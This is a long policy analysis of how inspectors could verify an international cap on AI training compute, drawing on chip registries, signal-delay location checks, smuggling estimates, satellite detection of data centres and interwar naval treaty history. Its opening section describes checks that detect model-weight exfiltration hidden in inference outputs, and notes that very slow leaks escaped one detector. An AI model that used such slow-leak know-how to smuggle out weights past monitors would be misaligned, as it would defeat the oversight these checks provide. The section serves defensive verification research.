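Inference may use most of a site's chip-hours, so inspectors need to confirm that it happened. They can re-run a sample of the responses. A model normally picks each word partly at random, but if the operator records the starting point of the random numbers, a second computer can reproduce the choice almost exactly.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested this on four models, using a separate server to check the responses. The aim was to stop a thief from smuggling out a model's weights inside ordinary-looking answers. For one 30-billion-parameter model, the check left less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the output available for smuggling, with a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

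Inspectors enforcing a compute cap could use the same test to confirm that a declared model produced the declared responses. The test would not show whether the chips needed all the time the operator claimed, so inspectors would still have to estimate how efficiently the chips ran.

A test that runs continuously will eventually raise a false alarm, even at a very low error rate. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) offers a method that keeps the chance of ever raising one below a chosen level, however many responses it checks. The tradeoff is that it missed some very slow leaks, of a few hundredths of a bit per token, over 250 responses. Leaks that slow would take a long time to steal a whole model but could still reveal a small secret.

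### Chips from untrusted makers

Chinese and American inspectors have little reason to trust logs produced by each other's chips. The manufacturer designs the security features and approves the firmware, and its government could make it add a hidden way to switch off logging. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors scan a sample of chips and compare them with the published design, but a method for doing this reliably still needs work.

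Separate sensors avoid much of this problem because they can be simple enough for both sides to take apart. Re-running does not avoid it completely, because training gives slightly different results on different hardware. Inspectors would therefore want the same type of chip in the trusted cluster, and that chip might contain the same hidden fault. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip on other hardware would take around 10,000 times as much computing. Inspectors could instead accept a looser match and have the developer convert its code to run on chips they trust.

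### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Developers guard their training methods closely, and some governments will want to protect military work too. The trusted cluster is meant to protect both. The inspectors supply and operate the chips, while the host country guards the building, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave. Only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", comes out. This would reveal much less than the supervised reading of training data that the draft by Scher and colleagues allows.

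Human auditors could investigate more flexibly than a fixed program could, but they would remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues mention a proposal from Harack and colleagues to keep volunteer auditors physically isolated. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted computing facility "a tall order", and most of the technical methods they reviewed need years of development.

Even a meter carries some risk, since researchers have worked out the design of AI models from the magnetic fields around chips. The host would want to inspect every sensor and limit what data leave the site.

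If the two sides can't agree on how to check some chips, the draft by Scher and colleagues requires the owner to switch them off and lets inspectors verify that they stay off. Inspectors can do this with an ordinary power meter.

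## Counting chips and finding undeclared data centres

Inspectors can re-run training, read a meter or switch off a chip only at sites they know about. Verifying a compute cap therefore also requires a count of the world's AI chips and a way to find any that are unaccounted for. The naval powers had an easier job because each already knew which battleships the others had.

### Seventy ships by name

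The 1922 treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, lists by name and tonnage the 70 capital ships that the five powers could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their others, built or unfinished, except for two that the Americans could complete. A British captain who met a Japanese battleship that was neither on the list nor a declared replacement could therefore have recognised it as illegal without knowing its tonnage.

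The scrapping rules were just as specific. Within six months of the treaty coming into force, a navy had to remove or destroy each condemned ship's guns, ammunition, torpedoes, radio and aiming instruments. It also had to take out either the engines or the conning tower and side armour. Within eighteen months it had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target, and could keep only one target ship at a time. Breaking up had to include the machinery, boilers, armour and plating, so that nobody could store the hull and rebuild it later.

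The 1930 treaty let Japan keep the battlecruiser *Hiei* as a training ship if it removed some of the guns, armour and boilers. After the treaties expired, the navy put them back, and *Hiei* fought as a battleship in 1942.

An AI chip in a locked storeroom could return to use much faster than *Hiei* did, because its owner would only have to plug it in. As long as the chip was worth using, inspectors would have to keep checking that it was off. Shredding it would make these checks unnecessary, but would cost the owner perhaps $30,000 per chip. A treaty could copy the naval timetable by requiring owners to switch off surplus chips at once and allowing more time to destroy the chips or move them to a monitored site.

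### Islands closed to naval observers

The naval agreements were weaker on bases and fortifications than on ships. Japan had occupied Germany's Pacific islands north of the equator in 1914, and the League of Nations later gave it a mandate to govern them. The islands, which included the Carolines, the Marshalls and most of the Marianas, lay across the route from Hawaii to the Philippines. The mandate banned fortifications and military bases there. Article XIX of the Washington treaty, which froze fortifications on many other Pacific islands, lists the Japanese territories it covers but does not include the mandated islands.

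Japan sent the League a written report on the islands every year. But neither agreement gave foreign officers a right to inspect them, and in the 1930s Japan kept American warships out. American planners suspected Japan was building secret bases.

Evidence that emerged during and after the war only partly confirmed this. Japan had built airfields, harbour works and fuel tanks on the islands in the 1930s and described them as civilian. Most of the guns, garrisons and purely military construction came after 1939. When the Americans attacked Truk, the main anchorage, in February 1944, it was much less fortified than they had feared.

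Japan therefore probably kept to the ban for longer than American officers believed, and then broke it without anyone being able to prove the violation. Inspections could have calmed the early suspicions and found the later construction. They would not have settled every argument, because a navy can use an airfield on a small island whatever its stated purpose.

### Tracking chips from the factory

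Twenty million AI chips are too many to list in a treaty annex, but a database could record them all. In a chip registry, each chip gets an entry with its serial number when the factory makes it, and everyone who later handles the chip updates the entry. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that follows every new chip through manufacture, testing and packaging until someone installs it in a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse to let chips or chipmaking machines go anywhere else, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track.

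Counting chips is practical because so few companies make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and joins them to their memory on a scale no other company can yet match. Inspectors at a few sites could therefore count nearly all the chips as they were made. They could also check one company's figures against another's. For example, each H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If the memory makers had delivered five million stacks for H100s but the registry listed only 900,000 of the chips, inspectors would want to know what had happened to the remaining 500,000 stacks, some of which would be defective or still in a warehouse.

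If tracking failed completely, governments could stop chip production, because so few factories would have to close. Koopmanschap and Barten also doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips in the next few years. Even if the chips needed for a violation became simpler to make, the factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

These arguments depend on China's participation. Its factories make AI chips too, and an American registry would not include them.

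Tracking also gets harder once a chip leaves the factory. It may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling, according to Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, interviewed in Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?* In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says that BIS, which runs US export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export. BIS also has very few staff and little money for the job, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

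Most of the proposed agreements include few measures for this stage. Only three of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include inspections of chip factories, and only two include measures to detect illegal trade.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

A registry records where a chip should be. Location verification tests whether it is there, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argues in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* that the most promising method is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message over the internet and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

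distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres

away. It is usually a good deal closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays of its own.

An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply to a server in Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds. This limit makes the method harder to fool than GPS, whose weak signals a nearby transmitter can imitate. A slow reply is much weaker evidence than a fast one, because the chip may have moved or the network may be busy.

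The server has to be in a suitable place, because a circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres around Singapore includes no part of mainland China, but the same circle around Hanoi includes Guangzhou. Regulators could narrow down a chip's location by using several servers, since the chip has to be where their circles overlap. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back.

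The chip also has to prove its identity by signing the reply with a secret key. Otherwise a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer in its place. Anyone who copied the key out of the chip could still do this. IAPS nonetheless concluded that a software-only version was feasible and relatively cheap, and would work best with a central registry.

Accuracy to within twenty miles is enough for export controls, which mainly depend on whether a chip is in China. Under a compute cap, the United States and China would both have many legal chips, and inspectors would need to know whether each one was in its declared building. A chip in a secret data centre ten miles away could pass the test, so inspectors would still have to visit the declared site and count the chips.

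### CSET's comparison of methods

In a 2026 CSET study, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared signal delay with the alternatives. They looked at five groups of methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, signal delay and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

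The study assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. In a video inspection, for instance, an owner might be able to point the camera at the wrong server.

The researchers compared the two methods that passed, physical inspections and signal delay, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay in any scenario. This is plausible because a server can contact thousands of chips a day, while an inspector has to travel to each data centre.

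The result is less certain than the number of scenarios suggests, because they all come from one model. If that model leaves out a cheap way for smugglers to fake replies, every scenario could be wrong in the same direction. Feldgoise told Tavenner that signal delay has "serious limitations" and that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. He recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets the four criteria and use physical inspections to follow up suspicious cases.

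The ranking might also be different for a treaty. CSET assessed tools for catching smugglers, but treaty inspectors would have to worry about a government that could take chips apart in a well-equipped laboratory and copy their keys. Inspectors might reasonably pay more per chip for a method that was harder for a state to defeat.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

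The number of smuggled chips is very uncertain. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum. To estimate the total, researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, built statistical models that also allow for undiscovered schemes. The total is twice the number of chips discovered if half of the smuggled chips remain hidden, and ten times if 90 per cent do. Feldgoise regards this hidden share as the main source of uncertainty. The cases that investigators discover may also not be typical of the rest.

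Individual cases at least show that large shipments get through. AI Frontiers describes a New York Times report of a market vendor arranging a shipment to Shenzhen worth over $100 million, and a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. The routes include university purchases and shipments through Southeast Asia. The paper also examines who owns a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips and was already under American scrutiny.

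Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". This was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Huang also said Nvidia had complied with export controls. Both statements could be true, because a company can sell legally to a distributor that later breaks the law.

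The senators were also worried about chips that never enter China. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the chairman, Tim Scott, refers to reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Checking the chips' locations would not reveal this remote use.

Even a small part of the estimated total could be enough to break a low cap. One per cent of 450,000 chips is 4,500. If these were all H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform 10^24 FLOP in about six and a half days. A run of 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed caps, would take all 450,000 chips, working together, about 65 days.

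Smuggling under export controls is an imperfect guide to what would happen under a treaty. China's government has no duty to enforce American export rules, but it would have to enforce a treaty it had signed. Honest enforcement should make smuggling much harder, but if the government wanted to cheat, it could organise the smuggling itself, with far more resources than a market vendor in Shenzhen.

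### The Chip Security Act

Eight US House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill would require companies such as Nvidia to equip chips with location-verification technology before exporting them. Senator Tom Cotton has a similar bill in the Senate.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Under its main provision, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exported chips within a year of the act becoming law. The department could choose signal delay or another method, including "periodic" audits at the buyer's site.

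Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits need not be random or unannounced. An owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The same weakness could ruin inspections under a compute cap, but a treaty could avoid it by giving inspectors the right to arrive at short notice.

Rehman also thinks that a year is too long and suspects that industry pressure extended the deadlines, which were shorter in the original bill. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* offers some support for the longer deadline, because it selects methods that the government could put in place in about a year.

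Supporters hope to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a July move to add three export control measures aimed at China. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

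On 3 December Tim Scott backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His support probably helps the Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills that lawmakers have considered for the defence package. Committee members still had to get the measures into the final text, due later in December.

Chip companies have opposed the mandate. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia was more positive in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) summarises his account. He had nothing from Nvidia in writing, but he recalled its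 representatives answering his technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account of an unrecorded conversation is not strong evidence on its own, but it fits what Nvidia has said elsewhere. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, quotes the company as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop" and says working prototypes already exist on H100s.

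Trade associations also argue that the technology needs years of review and must first be "validated at a global deployment scale". The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test it on that scale without deploying it. The associations are right that a system that works on a few chips may fail on millions. A law could allow for this by starting with the newest chips in a few countries.

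Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks could help a great deal against smuggling but very little against remote use of rented chips.

Nvidia has meanwhile begun to require some checks itself. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia announced the requirement on 30 November. "Neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

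This weakens the argument that location checks are infeasible. However, Nvidia gave no start date, and Voltgrid News says the tool covers just over 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of the 20.2 million in the world. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, and a Chinese inspector would have little reason to accept the results.

### Finding a data centre from outside

Some chips will be missing from any registry, because companies bought millions of them before one existed. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI to show how many chips researchers can trace from public information. Epoch AI identified the owners of 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78 per cent. It attributed another 1.12 million to China in general, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

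Investigators may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres, which used permits, company documents and satellite images, located only 15 per cent of the world's chips. A search that included smaller sites would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, but that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

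Cooling equipment is the main sign of a data centre in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, all of which it must release as heat, yet the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. A large array of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

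A smaller data centre can use the same cooling equipment as the buildings around it. The times in the table are based on the assumption that the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed.

| H100s at the site | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 10 months |
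| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 800 years |

Satellite surveillance therefore suits a high cap much better than a low one. To exceed 10^27 FLOP within a year, a violator would need a site too large to hide easily. A violator could exceed 10^24 FLOP in about a month with 1,000 chips, in a building that looks like a supermarket from above. Scher and colleagues' low cap would stop more of the dangerous training if everyone obeyed it, but detecting hidden sites would be the hardest part of verifying it.

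The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study by Joshua Clymer in 2025. His program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one such study can show that detection is possible at 10 megawatts but cannot rule it out below that. Intelligence agencies may have better methods. Four missed sites are also very little evidence of how detection declines with size.

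Electricity records have a similar limit. A 2023 estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A hidden site of about 0.1 megawatts would also be one of millions of commercial customers with similar electricity use. Inspectors would need the local power company's help, and a cheating government could forbid the company to give it.

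These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. A government could put its chips inside a factory that already used a lot of power and had its own cooling plant. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They also warn that concealment has been little studied.

The million or so missing chips are a rough upper limit on what a violator could collect. Running them all at one site would take about a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, so a violator would more likely spread them out. They would fill a thousand sites of 1,000 chips each, though one owner is unlikely to have them all.

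If a registry captured all new production, the hidden stock could not grow, and some of its chips would fail each year. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, each surviving chip would become three times as useful each year. The threat from these chips could therefore increase for several years after an agreement began.

People who work at a hidden site may be a better source of evidence than satellites. Somebody has to install the chips, maintain the cooling and pay the electricity bill. Five of the eight proposals include protection for whistleblowers, though a small site has fewer staff who might report it.

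Six of the proposals also include challenge inspections, which let inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice. Foreign navies had no such right in Japan's mandated islands. A government might still refuse to admit foreigners to a military base, and it could have good reasons to do so even if it was hiding no AI chips there.

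## What governments did about suspected cheating

When British officials found in 1936 that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was about 1,700 tons over the limit, they had unusually good evidence of a breach, but their government took no public action. A complaint would have achieved little, because none of the naval treaties set a penalty. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's 1968 study, a breach by one party traditionally released the others as soon as they detected it. Britain's remedy would therefore have been to build oversized cruisers of its own, which would have cost money and probably ended the limit for everyone. The treaty also had only four months left to run.

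### Britain's silence

Britain had a diplomatic reason to avoid a quarrel with Italy. The London treaty of March 1936 reduced the maximum gun for battleships from 16 inches to 14, as Britain had proposed. According to Naval Gazing, the limit would return to 16 inches unless all five Washington powers signed by April 1937. Italy had not signed, and accusing it of fraud was unlikely to persuade it to. That this explains Britain's silence is an inference from the dates, but doubts about the evidence can't explain it, since the officials had seen the whole ship.

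Britain did complain when a dispute carried less risk. Jon Hoffman, a Marine Corps major who taught history at the US Naval Academy, wrote in 1991 that Britain had objected to how extensively the Americans were modernising their old battleships.

Britain dealt with a visible German breach by making it legal. The Treaty of Versailles limited German armoured ships to 10,000 tons. At Nuremberg, Admiral Raeder's lawyer asked him whether any foreign expert who sighted the new ships would see that 10,000 tons had become 26,000. "Yes, of course," Raeder replied, according to the testimony on the Battleship Bismarck Website. The June 1935 agreement between Britain and Germany allowed ships of that size before an expert could have sighted one.

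The British government thought Germany's naval offer was a good one. Bingham, the American ambassador in London, sent Washington a "secret" British summary of the offer, under which the German fleet would never exceed 35 per cent of the British one. Britain called this a contribution "of the greatest importance" and hoped it would lead to a wider agreement, according to NavWeaps' *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs*. In July the Admiralty told Parliament that Germany's published building programme was in no way contrary to the agreement, according to a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

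As Raeder's lawyer argued at Nuremberg, the false ship weights Germany declared did not break the 35 per cent ceiling. In November 1937 the British naval journalist Hector Bywater repeated the declared weights in a report, Papers Past's *German Navy*, which also states that the programme conformed to the ratio. This was correct for battleships, although the individual weights were false. Britain could not have punished Germany for them without risking the limit it cared about most.

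The British Admiralty wanted the 1935 agreement with Germany, both to prevent a race in numbers and to learn what Germany was building. In a book on the Royal Navy and Nazi Germany, the historian Joseph Maiolo argues that the Admiralty's enthusiasm was far more rational than earlier studies had suggested. Some accounts instead blame the agreement on politicians who wanted good relations with Hitler and did not want to pay for more ships. Money did matter in British naval policy. Lord Chatfield, a British admiral, complained that the Foreign Office and the Treasury had defeated the Admiralty over the treaty of 1930.

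The evidence against *Bismarck* was also poor until the ship was afloat, and not conclusive even then. Four months after it sank, a newspaper article held by the National Library of New Zealand compared its published dimensions with those of other battleships and estimated its size at "perhaps as much as 40,000 tons". With such evidence, a government could have questioned Germany but could not have proved a breach. Doubt therefore plausibly explains Britain's caution over *Bismarck* before 1939, while diplomacy and the lack of a useful remedy better explain its silence over *Gorizia*.

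### Inspection and compliance between the wars

The Allies had much better information about German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, but it did not help them much. Their commissions inspected Germany's forces and measured the violations with what the 1968 study calls "remarkable accuracy". The commissions could not force Germany to correct anything, so they first took complaints to the German government. If that failed, the complaint went to the Conference of Ambassadors, a committee of Allied diplomats that negotiated with Berlin. The ambassadors' last resort was to recommend that Allied troops occupy Germany's frontier provinces. Britain in particular often thought this too drastic for the violation in question, so the Allies increasingly let violations pass.

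The study compared Versailles with other agreements of the period and found no meaningful relationship between supervision and compliance. If anything, the treaties with the most inspection had the most violations. This comparison is the basis for the study's view that consent matters more than supervision.

| Agreement | Origin | Supervision | Violations in the 1968 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, on German arms | Imposed by the victors | Commissions with wide powers to inspect | Many |
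| Lausanne, on the Turkish Straits | Partly imposed, partly negotiated | A commission that observed and reported | None found |
| Åland Islands | Negotiated | Complaints to the League of Nations | None found |
| Spitsbergen; Russia and Finland | Negotiated | None | None found |
| Naval treaties | Negotiated | None | None confirmed |

The comparison cannot separate the effects of consent from those of inspection. The victors insisted on inspecting Germany because they expected it to cheat, and Germany cheated partly because it resented the terms. None of the freely negotiated treaties had strong inspection, so the table doesn't show whether inspection improves compliance when both sides want the agreement. The Straits commission comes closest, but it was weak, and the League always sided with Turkey when Turkey and the commission disagreed about what the treaty meant.

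The last row is also wrong, because the study dismissed the Nuremberg charge about Germany's oversized battleships, and the German navy's own memo proves that charge. Consent was evidently a less reliable safeguard than the study suggested.

Versailles is better evidence for the narrower point that accurate inspection achieves little if governments are unwilling to use the only available penalty. It may also be relevant to countries other than the United States and China under a compute cap. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, those two would negotiate the terms and then bring in other countries, using economic sanctions if necessary. A government that joined under such pressure would be in a position more like Germany's in 1919 than Britain's in 1922.

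### How much the cheating mattered

Historians of the British and American navies have often condemned the treaties as naive. They argue that honest governments kept their ships within the limits while Germany, Italy and Japan secretly built heavier ones, and that the public trusted the treaties and saw no need to pay for a larger fleet. The extra weight gave an individual ship an advantage, because designers could use it for armour, guns or fuel.

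Hoffman disputes that this affected the war. Japan understated the displacement of its new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, but he attributes its early victories around Guadalcanal to tactics, training and better weapons. Aircraft decided most later battles, and the United States won nearly all the remaining gun battles. He also points out that the 72,000-ton *Yamato* class, which critics often cite as cheating, broke no treaty, because Japan laid down the first ship in 1937, after the limits had expired.

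The United States also lost more by not building than through other countries' fraud. In 1936 Japan had 79,000 tons of carriers, almost its full allowance of 81,000, while the United States was more than 50,000 tons below its limit of 135,000. Germany concealed about 24,000 tons across its four battleships, less than half the carrier tonnage the United States had chosen not to build.

The treaties may have encouraged this neglect. The 1968 study says that public support for naval reduction became so strong that American leaders found it difficult to rearm even when a new treaty was no longer possible. But Congress had started cutting before any treaty existed. It rejected President Wilson's building programme in 1919 and reduced the navy's budget again the next year. President Hoover, in office from 1929 to 1933, did not ask for any new ships.

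Japan gained most in the ship types whose total tonnage the Washington treaty did not limit. By 1927 it had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers built or under construction, compared with 155,000 for the United States, and it had 72 postwar destroyers to the Americans' 12. Hoffman argues that the 1930 treaty then stopped the gap from widening. In 1930 and 1931 Japanese building did fall to its lowest level since the war, but a liberal government was also cutting spending. Battleships provide stronger evidence that the treaties restrained Japan, because it completed none during the fifteen-year pause.

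Naval Gazing adds that the limits also restricted how much a navy could cheat. A navy could pass off a 12,000-ton cruiser as a 10,000-ton one, but not a 20,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns. The treaties seem to have restrained Japan more than the cheating harmed Britain and the United States.

This conclusion is less reassuring for a compute cap. A navy could not make a ship twice as heavy as declared without other navies noticing the longer hull or bigger guns. The size of an undeclared training run is limited only by the number of chips the violator can hide.

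### What inspectors would learn in a data centre

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who study arms control, argue that states rarely agree to be inspected because the transparency needed to confirm compliance "might also reveal vulnerabilities" that the inspecting side could exploit in an arms race or a war (quoted in Lamberth and Scharre). An agreement is possible only if some level of access satisfies the inspecting side and is still safe for the side being inspected.

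In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Scientists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake by seismograph, so verification required inspectors, who could also spy. The two sides disagreed on other points too, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that would have required such inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) uses this case to show that governments, not their scientists, decide how much doubt to accept.

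How hard it is to verify a limit depends on the technology. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use, so a government can learn a lot about it from satellite images without seeing much else. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector has to go inside the factory to find out which. Daley places data centres between the two. Their power supplies and cooling plants are visible, but the same chips may do commercial work one day and military work the next.

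To confirm that a training run stayed below a cap, inspectors might ask for the number of chips, the network layout, usage records and details of the training. From these they could also work out how quickly a country can assemble computing power for an emergency, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support its armed forces. They might also learn how a leading company organises its research. By combining even simple totals with satellite images and job advertisements, they could work out when the company ran its experiments. The inspected country also has to consider what better AI systems could extract from the same records years later.

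Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. He proposes that inspection equipment reveal only whether the inspected side is complying, and that the inspected side be able to check what the equipment collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a government across a whole treaty.

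The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes some allowance for secrecy by letting sensitive sites rely more on automatic monitoring and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas. This would make the agreement easier for armed forces and intelligence agencies to accept, but their data centres are also the most natural places for a government to hide a forbidden run. The draft also limits secrecy by requiring the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Each could then judge the evidence for itself, but companies would have to rely on the rival government to protect their secrets.

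### The claim that China would sign and cheat

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that Beijing wants AI agreements because it "intends to cheat". Dodge and Hochberg say that American courts would make American companies obey an agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did. They add that China would gain if everyone else slowed down, because it is behind in advanced chips and leading models. They would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, and have the United States develop AI as quickly as possible.

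Verification researchers already assume that states will try to cheat. Scher and Thiergart plan for governments that spend billions of dollars to defeat inspectors. They aim to make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long.

Dodge and Hochberg also say that verification is almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. This is a good objection to a treaty on how people use AI, but it does not apply to a cap on training, which inspectors would check through chips and records. They argue that computing time and electricity cannot be inspected or capped either. That is overstated for declared sites, where inspectors could re-run work and count equipment, but more convincing for small hidden sites, which could still break a low cap.

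Dodge and Hochberg's own policy, export controls, has a similar weakness. It requires governments to know where chips go, and they admit that current enforcement is leaky. Under a treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would at least visit sites in each other's countries.

Lamberth and Scharre also mention that the Allies knew of German violations of the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act. This supports their doubts about enforcement more than their doubts about detection. They are probably right that the risks of a treaty would be unequal, since an American company would find it harder than a Chinese state laboratory to keep its employees quiet. But the United States would not have to stay bound for long once it had proof. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the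 other, though democracies were sometimes slower to respond in kind. Peacetime may be different, as Britain's silence over *Gorizia* suggests.

Daley says that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint, and that a country that expected a small lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to accept monitoring. He therefore starts with a weaker agreement, in which both sides may continue to develop AI but each declares and monitors large training runs so that neither is taken by surprise.

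### Penalties in the draft agreements

Research on responding to violations is much less developed than research on detecting them. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish between an agreement's rules, the institution that punishes violations and the technical means of checking compliance, and analyse only the last. Scher and Thiergart also leave out enforcement. Baker and colleagues treat the response to a serious violation as an open question and list some options. The other parties could stop complying, impose sanctions or export controls, withdraw security guarantees or a share of AI's benefits, or attack the violator's computers or buildings.

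Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what penalties will follow. These would increase in stages, starting with measures such as stricter inspection or the loss of access to the other side's market. That would avoid the problem of Versailles, where the official penalty was too severe for most violations. Inspectors would also have to act during training, because a penalty can't undo the breach once someone has finished and copied a forbidden model.

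Scher and colleagues' draft is more specific. Its Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, has the main role.

| Stage | What the draft provides | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The accused government acknowledges it within 36 hours and explains within 5 days | Any party may complain |
| Challenge inspection | Access within 24 hours, with at most 20 inspections a year in one country | Executive Council, by consensus |
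| Penalties | More monitoring, surrender of AI hardware, a call for sanctions | Executive Council |
| "Protective Actions" | Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military attack, as a last resort | Any party, with later review by the council |

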